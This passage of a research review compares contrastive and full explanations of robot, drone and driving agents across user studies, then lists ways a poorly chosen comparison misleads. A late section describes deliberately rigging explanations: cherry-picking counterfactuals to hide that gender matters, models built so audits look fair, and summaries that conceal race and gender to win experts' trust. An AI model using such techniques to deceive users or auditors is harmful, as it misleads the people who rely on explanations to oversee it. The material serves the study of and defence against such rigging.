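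| The drone has agreed to guide a responder, but its battery is low | Flew towards a charging station | It wasn't at the charging station | Full |
| The drone has collected supplies for a responder | Handed them over | It is with the responder and holding the supplies, which are still undelivered | No clear preference |
| The drone has not yet collected the supplies | Flew towards the depot | It isn't holding the supplies and isn't at the depot | No clear preference |

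People liked the contrastive answer in some situations and disliked it in others, and the four clear preferences were all statistically significant (*p* < 0.005).

The pancake-flipping scenario suggests why. The robot has made the mixture and cooked the first side of a pancake, which it then flips with a spatula. The full explanation is that the first side is ready, the robot wants to cook pancakes, it wants to make pancakes, and it has a spatula. The contrastive explanation is only that it has a spatula.

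That answer makes sense if the foil is flipping the pancake by throwing it in the air, as it was in the program. The pancake being ready is a reason to flip it by either method, so the program filtered that reason out. But a person watching someone cook is more likely to wonder why they flipped the pancake now instead of leaving it a bit longer, and the right answer to that question is that the pancake was ready. The explanation didn't mention throwing, so participants couldn't tell which question it was meant to answer.

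Winikoff offers this as a plausible reading and didn't ask participants which foil they had in mind, but the drone with the low battery also fits it. Most people would probably want to know why the drone flew off instead of guiding the responder, and the reason is its low battery. The program's foil, however, was charging the battery. A low battery is a reason both to charge and to fly to the charging station, so the program left that reason out. Naming the foil in the explanation can't have helped much, since few people would ask why a drone flew to a charging station instead of charging. With the mixer, by contrast, nearly everyone would think of the same alternative to mixing by hand.

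The last two situations are harder to interpret because of an error in the materials. The drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but both full explanations described its task as guiding the responder. This may have put some people off an explanation they would otherwise have preferred.

Participants rated the quality of the explanations they had been reading, without seeing the other kind alongside. Their ratings of full and contrastive explanations did not differ significantly in any of the six situations. There was also no difference in how many thought the level of detail was about right.

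### Trust and confidence

Before comparing the explanations, Winikoff's participants went through the six situations in one of three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The table gives their median trust in each system on a five-point scale.

| Group | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| No explanation | 3.33 | 3.50 |
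| Full explanations | 3.00 | 3.17 |

People trusted both the robot (*p* = 0.009) and the drone (*p* = 0.04) more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, so the difference may be due as much to full explanations reducing trust as to contrastive ones increasing it. (The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations in one place.)

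Answers to another question support that reading. Winikoff asked participants whether the system had done what it should in each situation. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were less confident that it had than people given no explanation (*p* = 0.01 in both). These were the flipped pancake and the drone with the low battery, the same two situations in which people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. People can therefore prefer an explanation that leaves them less sure the agent was right.

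Winikoff speculates that explanations reduce confidence when they are too long or complex. He also points to a 2019 study of a health app for children with diabetes, in which explanations made people less likely to follow the app's recommendations. The researchers suspected the explanations had told people things they already knew.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Winikoff ran many tests, and several p-values were only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. He also excluded people partly because of their answers about trust, which was one of the outcomes he measured. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was the right response, and the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a system that didn't deserve it.

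### Predicting what the agent will do

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested how well people could predict an agent's moves from an explanation of its whole policy. Participants predicted how a player called Bob would move at a marked point in a maze. The full explanation was a decision tree in which every branch ended in one of Bob's moves, such as "up" or "stay put". The contrastive explanation compared Bob with another player, Alice, whose policy participants had memorised. Alice goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if the way is blocked. Some branches of the contrastive tree ended in a move, and others in "same as Alice".

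A contrast like this can save space if Bob and Alice mostly agree, but it doesn't always. The researchers therefore chose policies for which each kind of tree was either small (4 or 5 endpoints) or large (9 or 10), giving four combinations. Every participant answered questions using both kinds of explanation.

| Size of the trees | Correct with full | Correct with contrastive | Which was faster | Which felt easier |
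|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference | Full |
| Full small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Full | Full |
| Full large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Full | No significant difference |

None of the differences in accuracy were significant. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly beat full ones on any measure, even when they were about half the size. When both trees were large, people answered faster with full explanations. The paper gives two *p*-values for this difference, 0.0074 in the main text and 0.000074 in the appendix. With about 50 pairs of answers, the reported *t* = −4.33 fits the smaller value, so the evidence for this difference is stronger than the main text's *p*-value implies.

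The researchers kept only 51 of 87 participants because the other 36 failed the practice questions twice, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. All the trees also had to be small enough to fit on a screen. Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive explanations might do better against a full tree that is too big to follow, which is arguably where people most need a shorter explanation.

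These trees describe what Bob does, not why he does it. The contrast shortens that description, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether someone who asks "why Right rather than Left?" would learn more from hearing about the crowd than from hearing every reason.

In 2023, Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether state-based contrasts help people predict an agent's actions, using the game in which an agent shoots a dragon. They recruited 153 people and kept 121. Participants saw ten situations with the action the agent took in each, along with two altered situations in which it would have fired or cut down an obstacle instead. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations, and repeated this for a second agent.

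People who saw RACCER's reachable states predicted 76.2% of the actions correctly, compared with 70.9% for people who saw states from the generative network (*p* = 0.02, one-tailed). This is evidence that the choice of altered state makes a modest difference. We can't tell from these results whether either kind of explanation helps, because there was no group without explanations, and people could have learned a lot just from watching the agent in the first ten situations.

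One of the two agents went around walls to save costs, and the other cut straight through them to save time. Participants had to say which agent they would use to keep costs down and which they would use if they were in a hurry. Those who had seen RACCER's explanations chose correctly 53.2% of the time, and the others 58.6%. Guessing would give 50%. So people could predict about three quarters of the agents' moves and still do little better than chance at choosing the right agent for a goal.

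### Working out what the agent wants

Amitai and colleagues asked people about agents' priorities more directly. Their three simulated cars put different weights on lane changes, speed and keeping right. Participants watched each car in four situations and then judged which of two rewards it weighted more heavily. In the first study, the researchers assigned each person one type of explanation and analysed answers from 115 people. In the second, 49 people each saw all three types of explanation but not the plain videos.

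| What people saw | Score in study 1 | Score in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the car only | 0.31 | – |
| Paired runs showing the fact and the foil | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Paired runs and reward bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. The paper also states that paired runs and reward bars each led to better-than-random performance, but both score below 0.5. Guessing should give 0.5, because the paper's example question offers only two answers, high speed and lane changing. The claim could be right if participants also had a third option, such as "no preference", which would lower the chance level to about 0.33. However, the paper uses a coin toss as its benchmark when it describes a further experiment, which suggests that 0.5 is the right comparison.

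If so, most of these people would have done better by guessing. Scores well below chance usually mean that something is misleading people. For example, a car rewarded for being in the right-hand lane has to change lanes to get there, so a viewer could easily conclude that it is rewarded for changing lanes. Amitai and colleagues mention that these two rewards were hard to tell apart for one of the cars. Reward bars show the two rewards separately, while the paired runs show how they affect the car's driving.

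Some of the improvement with the combined version may have come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from adding the video. As the paper describes them, the bars on their own covered only the action the car chose, while the combined version also had bars for the foil. A fairer test would have included a group that saw both sets of bars without the paired runs.

People's impressions didn't reliably reflect how much they had learned. In the first study, average confidence was 4.04 out of 5 with paired runs alone and 4.03 with the combination, although the second group got 50% more answers right. People who saw the plain videos scored lowest but had the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. When the 49 people in the second study ranked the three types of explanation, 28 put paired runs first and 26 put the combination last. Some found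 the combination confusing or too much to take in. The combination was also always shown last, which may have affected both its score and its ranking.

Amitai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. In 2019, Anderson and others gave people reward bars, highlighted images showing what the agent was responding to, both, or neither. Only the people given both described the agent significantly better than those given neither.

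### Finding out what went wrong

An explanation could be most useful after a failure, and here the two most relevant experiments disagree.

In the 2024 ACTER study, Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people ten car crashes with explanations. Half the participants saw explanations that included a sequence of actions that would have prevented the crash. The other half saw only which action to change. Participants then saw nine more crashes without explanations and had to identify which earlier action to change in each and what the car should have done instead.

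| | Saw the alternative actions | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected it | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Seeing what the car could have done made no significant difference to either task. But participants who saw it rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the car. Gajcin and Dusparic find this false confidence worrying, since it could lead people to rely on a system they don't understand. They also suggest that the task may have been too complicated for non-experts, because it involved several actions in a row. Again, every participant had some kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show whether seeing which action to change itself helped.

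Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, got a much better result with a state-based contrast. Their agent learns a world model, which predicts the state that will follow an action. The researchers also trained a reverse model, which predicts the previous state from an action and the state it led to. To explain a mistake, the program starts from the action the user wanted, predicts the state it would have led to, and then uses the reverse model to produce a picture of how the agent's surroundings should have looked for it to take that action.

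The agent made coffee in a simple two-dimensional game. The recipes were fictional and used things like lava, so that participants couldn't work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed one thing in the environment, and the agent failed or wasted time. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw the generated pictures. Everyone then had to choose the right object and what had happened to it, each from a list of four, so random guesses would be right about 6% of the time.

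| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked the way to an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The effect is large, and all the differences are significant. People who saw the pictures also found the task less demanding and took no longer to do it. In the first row, the missing object had no role in the recipe, but the agent had come to rely on it anyway, much as the floor-colour robot relies on the floor. People found this fault the hardest to spot.

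The experiment's setup favoured the explanations, though. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agent in an environment that never changed, so that any later change would cause it to make mistakes. A picture of what the agent expected therefore looked much like the original environment, and participants could find the answer by comparing it with the altered one. An agent trained in more varied conditions would have no single expected scene to show. The study also compared the explanations only with no explanation, so it doesn't show that a contrast works better than another explanation containing the same information.

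People who saw the pictures also trusted the agent more (*p* = 0.03), even though they had just watched it go wrong four times. The added trust could be reasonable if they now knew when to rely on the agent, or it could be the kind of misplaced trust that Winikoff's study could not detect.

### Deciding who was at fault

After a road accident, people may care more about who caused the crash than about the car's reasons. *Towards Accountability*, a 2021 driving study by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, found that the type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions, and that contrastive explanations could help people assign responsibility. According to Winikoff, people given contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning responsibility for collisions and near misses than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but they didn't understand the car's behaviour significantly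 better.

In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022), 101 participants looked at drawings of 24 driving scenarios, with captions that answered one of four questions: why, why not, what if, or what the car was doing. They then took a 30-question quiz without captions. Ten questions asked who had broken the rules of the road, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement best fitted the scene.

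In one near miss, another car pulls out of a side road and the self-driving car stops. The "what" caption is that the self-driving car stopped to avoid a collision. The "why not" caption is that the self-driving car can't continue because a vehicle unexpectedly came out of the side road, and that vehicles on side roads have to give way.

The researchers wrote the captions by hand from templates that varied more than the contrast. After a collision, the "why" caption described the unexpected event and the rule that someone had broken. The "why not" caption also had to explain why the self-driving car was in the right and why it hadn't reacted in time. People need those facts to decide who was to blame, so the advantage of "why not" captions could come from this information rather than from the comparison with a foil.

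### Why the results differ

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations were slower because people had to keep Alice's policy in mind. Participants hadn't forgotten the policy, since 98% answered a question about it correctly halfway through, but applying it could still take effort. If this were the only cause, questions that ended in "same as Alice" should have taken longer than questions that ended in a move. The appendix lists a test of "contrast reference impact", which appears to make this comparison, and it found no significant difference (*p* = 0.60). Having to be ready to use Alice's policy on every question may still have slowed people down. But this can't explain the results of studies where there was nothing to memorise, and Singh and colleagues found that their contrast made the task feel easier.

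The wrong foil better explains Winikoff's results, because participants preferred the alternative to the contrastive explanation in exactly the situations where its foil was odd. It could also explain the maze results, though less obviously. Participants knew Alice's policy but had no reason to expect Bob to follow it, so she was a familiar foil but not the one they would have chosen. It fits the car crash results less well, because ACTER didn't help even though it shows how the car could have avoided the crash, which is what anyone watching would want to know. The exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the only one here that varied just the choice of foil, only weakly supports this explanation.

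Some of the tasks were also too easy for any explanation to help. Winikoff's participants read that the robot had no mixer just before it gave that as its explanation. In the maze, people got most questions right with either kind of tree, so the researchers had to look for differences in speed. The crashes were too hard, as hardly anyone could correct them.

The most important factor seems to be whether the explanation contains the answer to the question people are asked. Singh and colleagues' participants had the explanation in front of them, and it pictured what they were looking for. ACTER's participants had to apply what they had learned from ten crashes to other crashes, which is much more like what a passenger or an operator would have to do. Contrasts had a lasting benefit in the exercise experiment, but the same few considerations came up every time in that experiment. None of the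 studies of agents compared how well people predicted an agent's actions in new situations after receiving contrastive explanations, full explanations or no explanation.

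## How can a badly chosen comparison mislead?

A contrastive explanation can be true in every detail and still mislead, because the foil determines which details it includes. This can happen in at least eight ways. Experiments with people bear on only a few of them, and mostly involve programs that give advice or classify things. The evidence for the rest comes from reasoning about how the methods work.

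### The asker had a different foil in mind

The pancake robot mentioned its spatula but not that the pancake was ready, because its foil was throwing the pancake rather than leaving it to cook. Similarly, if the program uses the second-best foil, the corridor robot fails an onlooker who was thinking of Wait, because its answer is about the crowd on the left.

This mistake is hard to notice because the answer sounds complete. The person might even take it as the answer to their own question and conclude that waiting would have meant passing seven people, when it would have meant passing one.

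Stating the foil in the answer ("rather than going Left") takes a few words and lets the person see the mismatch, but they still have to ask again to get the reason they wanted.

### The reason applies to the foil too

In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, which was an equally good reason to turn on the air conditioning. Someone who asks why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead needs a reason that favours only opening the door, such as wanting fresh air.

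A program makes this mistake if it picks the biggest reason for the fact without comparing it with the foil. Right's largest value is the 10 for delivering the parcel, so the program would answer every "why not?" question with "to deliver the parcel". Subtracting the foil's values fixes this when the foil is Left, because both actions have a 10 for delivery and these cancel out.

Explanations written by a language model have no such subtraction built in. He and colleagues therefore include a check for shared reasons in their instructions for scoring explanations of reward models. A set of reasons gets 2 points if it clearly separates the two responses, 1 if at least one reason also fits the foil or doesn't clearly separate them, and 0 if it doesn't meaningfully distinguish them. Another score covers whether each reason points in the right direction.

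This check can be too strict when the options differ in degree. "There are people in the way" is true of both corridors, but leaving it out would omit the main reason for avoiding the left one.

### The agent never had the option

Someone might ask the robot, "Why didn't you ask the people on the left to move?" even though it has no way to ask them. A program that maps the question to the nearest available action would explain why the robot didn't go Left, wrongly implying that the robot had considered asking and decided against it. A program that simulated an empty left corridor would find that Left was worth 8, and the robot would seem to have made a mistake.

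The correct answer is that the robot's designers gave it no way to speak to people, so the question becomes one about the designers' choice rather than the robot's.

If a question gets the fact wrong by asking why the agent did something it didn't do, Winikoff's answer is "I didn't". The equivalent answer for a foil is "I couldn't". His test for valid foils could trigger that answer when the agent's plans don't include the alternative, but not when the option was in the plan and unavailable at the time, as Ann's office was.

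This remedy requires a list of what the agent can do. The list is easy to get when the agent has three actions or follows a written plan, but harder when it can write and run its own code. The user studies discussed so far didn't measure how often people ask about options that don't exist.

### A weak foil makes any choice look good

Suppose the corridor robot could also drive into a wall. After 10 seconds it would hit the wall, which counts as a bump, and it would never deliver the parcel. That action is worth −11. The table shows Right's advantage over each of the three foils.

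| Foil | Delivery | Time | Bumps | Right's total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Wait | +1 | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| Drive into a wall | +10 | −3 | +9.5 | +16.5 |

The comparison with the wall is the least informative, even though it makes Right look best. Left beats the wall by 15.5 and Wait beats it by 13.5, so a robot that chose either of them could give an equally impressive explanation. The shortest sufficient explanation for avoiding the wall is that going Right gets the parcel delivered, but that is almost as true of Left and Wait.

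A program that always uses the lowest-valued action as the foil would routinely make this mistake. Amitai and colleagues mention that COViz could be set to use the worst action.

Something similar may have happened in the exercise experiment. When the program's advice was wrong, its foil was usually an even worse exercise. People with AI help got 14% of those questions right, while people who worked alone got 29% right. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people compared two poor options and picked the better one, and they propose testing a foil that is better than the recommendation. But people followed wrong advice just as often when they saw full explanations, which had no foil, so the experiment doesn't show that weak foils made things worse.

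Comparing the chosen action with the best available alternative avoids the wall problem. It doesn't help when the agent has misjudged its options, because the program usually takes the ranking from the agent. If the agent picks the action it estimates to have the highest value, that action will beat every foil by those estimates, including foils that are actually better.

### A near tie looks like a clear reason

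If there were five people on the left, Left and Right would both be worth 5.5. A robot that learned these values from experience couldn't determine that they were exactly equal. If it averaged the rewards from 100 trips down each corridor, the difference between its two averages would typically be wrong by about 0.5, because bumps are rare and heavily penalized.

If the error favours Right, the robot goes Right, and the program explains that passing four fewer people outweighs the longer trip. If the error favours Left, an identical robot goes Left, and its program explains that the shorter trip outweighs passing four more people. The differences in people and time are real, but chance determined which one outweighed the other.

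The original junction, with seven people on the left, isn't completely safe from this either. The standard error of the estimated difference, a measure of how far off it is likely to be, is

$$10\sqrt{\frac{(7+1)\times 0.05\times 0.95}{100}}\approx 0.6$$

where 10 is the cost of a bump, 0.05 is the chance of bumping into each person and 100 is the number of trips down each corridor. Right is really better by 1, so about one robot in 20 would wrongly prefer Left. Halving the error would take four times as many trips.

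The obvious remedy is to report the gap with its uncertainty, for example "Right is better by 1, give or take 0.6". The uncertainty matters because a large gap can rest on very little evidence. In *D'BEAST*, a simulated car rated braking and steering left 6.14 higher than accelerating straight ahead. That rating depended on one event in training, when going straight had taken the car off the road. Without that event, the car would have rated going straight 1.49 higher. A single bad experience was enough to reverse 25 of the 47 decisions *D'BEAST* examined. It picked decisions made shortly before an altered version of the agent failed, so the proportion may be lower for ordinary driving.

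Estimating the uncertainty may require training several copies of the agent or recording how often it tried each action. The result may also disappoint people, who tend to prefer causes to probabilities. Sometimes the best answer to "why Right rather than Left?" is that the two actions were nearly tied.

### The answer hides what the foil did better

"Going Right means passing six fewer people" is true, but it leaves out the 20 seconds that going Left would save. Someone who hears only this statement can't tell whether Right was better in every way or the robot made a trade-off.

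People can object to the robot's priorities only if they know that it gave up time to avoid bumps. The robot loses 0.1 for each second, and it would go Left if that penalty were more than 0.15. A person waiting for urgent medicine might think the penalty should be that high.

Van der Waa and colleagues' symmetric set difference avoids this problem. Buçinca and colleagues' program also avoided it, by listing the advantages of both options.

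Admitting a disadvantage didn't stop people from following wrong advice in the exercise experiment. But Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong predictions when it explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Making a full case for each side may work better than recommending one side while admitting a disadvantage, but neither experiment tested this directly, and neither involved an agent acting over time.

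Showing both sides also makes the explanation longer. When there are many types of reward, the program has to leave some out. A rule such as the minimal sufficient explanation at least makes it include the disadvantages that matter most.

### The foil's future depends on the agent

Someone who asks "why not Left?" may imagine a skilful trip down the left corridor, but the simulation shows how this robot would make the trip. Suppose the robot has rarely gone Left and never learned to steer around groups, so its chance of bumping into each person there is 10% instead of 5%. Left is then worth only 1 to this robot, but would be worth 4.5 to a more experienced one. The explanation makes the corridor look worse than it is, because part of the low value comes from the robot's poor steering.

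The foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues works in the same way, following the agent's usual behavior wherever the question doesn't specify an action. Such a simulation is suited to predicting what this robot would do, but not to judging whether the user's plan was good.

The simulation can also be inaccurate. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment if none is available, but that model is trained on little data from situations the agent rarely encounters. Ruggeri and colleagues found this pattern in their taxi environment, where the largest prediction errors usually involved foil actions.

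Even explanations that don't simulate the foil can be about situations the agent rarely meets. *D'BEAST* explains decisions taken from drives in which altered versions of the agent are about to fail. The original agent passed through the same state in only 38 of 140 cases. In the other 102, the explanation was about what it would have done in a state it didn't reach on that drive. State-based contrasts can also describe situations that are hard to reach, which Gajcin and Dusparic warn could waste users' time and reduce their trust.

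An explanation can reduce the confusion by stating which policy the agent follows after the foil and how much experience it has with that action. Judging the user's plan fairly requires a better way to continue it, such as a planner, and an accurate simulator to test it in.

### The agent may not have cared about the outcome

The floor-colour robot went Right to avoid a red floor, but simulated trips make it look as if it was avoiding bumps. Miller distinguishes between justifying a decision, which means showing why it is good, and explaining how the system made it. The simulated trips justify the robot's choice but don't explain it.

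Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that showing two outcomes doesn't explicitly explain why the agent chose one action over the other, so viewers have to infer its preferences. Yau and colleagues' argument about simulations is stronger, since a simulation shows what would happen now, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

One remedy is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes, as *D'BEAST* does with bad experiences in the training log. In 46 of the 47 decisions, removing a small group of these experiences, or just their penalties, made the agent choose the foil. Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the choice. But removing ordinary experiences of the foil, which carried no penalty, also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases that had such experiences, so the bad experiences were not always the only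 cause.

It is easy to conclude wrongly that the car steered left to avoid the large penalty for leaving the road. When the researchers removed only that penalty, the car continued to prefer steering left, by 0.48. Leaving the road still ended the run, which stopped the car from earning anything more.

This test is exact because the agent stores its values in a table and the program replays a fixed log. The same test on an agent with a neural network would usually require retraining or an approximation. Even the exact replay doesn't show how the agent would have explored if it had never had those experiences.

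### Choosing a comparison in order to mislead

Someone could also choose a misleading comparison on purpose and still give a true answer. For example, the corridor robot's operator could compare Right with Left to show that the robot avoids crowds, with Wait to show that it doesn't waste time, or with the wall to show that it is safe.

Miller notes that an explainer may want to win trust while the person asking wants to understand. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. A company that wants people to accept its product could use the same reasoning.

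The experiments on deliberate manipulation are about classifiers. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose program rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The program would have accepted her if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. The lender wants to hide that gender matters, so it reports that she would have been accepted at 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

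The lender's original rule was to report the explanation that changes the fewest features. This one changes three features instead of two, but it is slightly closer to the applicant on a standard measure of distance (1.025 compared with 1.044). The lender can therefore switch to that measure after seeing both explanations and claim that it reported the best one.

Hinns and colleagues found that selectively chosen explanations are hard to detect. In one test on real data, the explainer hid any explanation that involved changing a person's sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to pick the one with the fewest changes. A check of the first 10 cases found nothing wrong, but a check of 100 found 8 suspicious explanations. In a larger test, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones in 25 of 100 pairs of runs, so they looked better by the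 explainer's stated standard. Even an auditor with all the code can't tell which alternatives the explainer tried and discarded.

A dishonest developer can also build the deception into the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) studied methods that adjust a person's data in small steps until the model's decision changes. They trained models for which this search finds equally demanding changes for two groups, so an auditor would consider the model fair. If the developer first makes a small, secret change to one group's data, the search finds much easier changes for that group. In a loan example, adding half a year to men's ages had this effect.

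On loan and violent crime data, the secret change made the suggested changes 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group, without making the models less accurate. Starting the search from a slightly random point, limiting which features it can change, or using a simpler model made the explanations more robust.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the effect on trust. Their classifier used race and gender to help decide whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. They generated a summary of its rules that left out both features and emphasised acceptable ones, such as previous time in jail. A summary like this can match the classifier's decisions closely because other features carry much of the same information. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw the summary instead of the classifier's real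 rules. The summary wasn't contrastive, but the experiment shows that leaving out an objectionable reason can increase even experts' trust.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different misuse for agents, in which attackers use an explanation of what an agent responds to when deciding which parts of its observations to disturb. There seems to be no comparable experiment in which someone rigs a contrastive explanation of an agent to mislead its users. Such rigging is possible, though, because an explainer can choose among foils, measures of distance and simulated runs.

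Trust can also mislead people when nobody intends to deceive them. In the exercise experiment, people who scored higher on a measure of connection to the AI, which included trust, were more accurate with its help (*r* = 0.26) but also followed more of its wrong advice (*r* = 0.22). They learned no more than others did. These are only correlations, but they suggest that higher trust partly meant agreeing with the AI more often.

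### What the remedies cost

Five remedies address most of the problems with choosing and presenting a foil.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person name the foil | The wrong foil | An extra step, and the option may not exist |
| Show several foils | The wrong foil, weak foils, deliberate selection | More to read and compare |
| State how the program chose the foil | The wrong foil, weak foils | Very little, but the statement has to be true |
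| Show both sides | Hidden advantages of the foil | A longer answer |
| Report the gap and its uncertainty | Near ties | Extra computation and more numbers |

None of them reveals whether the agent cared about the outcomes shown. That takes a test in which the supposed reason changes.

Even asking people for the foil, seemingly the safest choice, can have drawbacks. In the exercise experiment, people who had to answer first rated the experience lower than people who saw a predicted foil. They also followed wrong advice 59% of the time, about as often as everyone else, although earlier research had found that committing to an answer first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, and that this cancels out the benefit of answering first. Someone who asks a robot "why not Left?" may not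 mind supplying the foil, because they volunteered it, whereas people in the experiment had to make a decision before they got any help.

Showing several foils would let the robot's user see the answers about Left and Wait together. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which a second suggestion sometimes made people rely less on an AI's advice, although their own contrasts had no such effect. But more comparisons take more effort to follow. Narayanan and colleagues point out that people have to keep referring to the contrast to use it, and many of Amitai and colleagues' participants ranked the most informative display last.

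It is easy to state where a foil came from, but people may not notice if the statement is false. In the exercise experiment, the program presented both random and predicted foils as what "many people" would choose. People rated the two about equally, so good ratings don't show that a program is using the right foil.

Preventing manipulation also conflicts with answering the person's question. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the whole procedure in advance, including any random seeds, so that the explainer can't pick a convenient answer afterwards. Winikoff wants the foil to match what the user expected, which varies from person to person. A program could do both by always showing the second-best foil first and then answering about any other foil the person names. The corridor robot would tell everyone about the crowd on the left, and anyone who wondered why it didn't wait would have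 to ask one more question.
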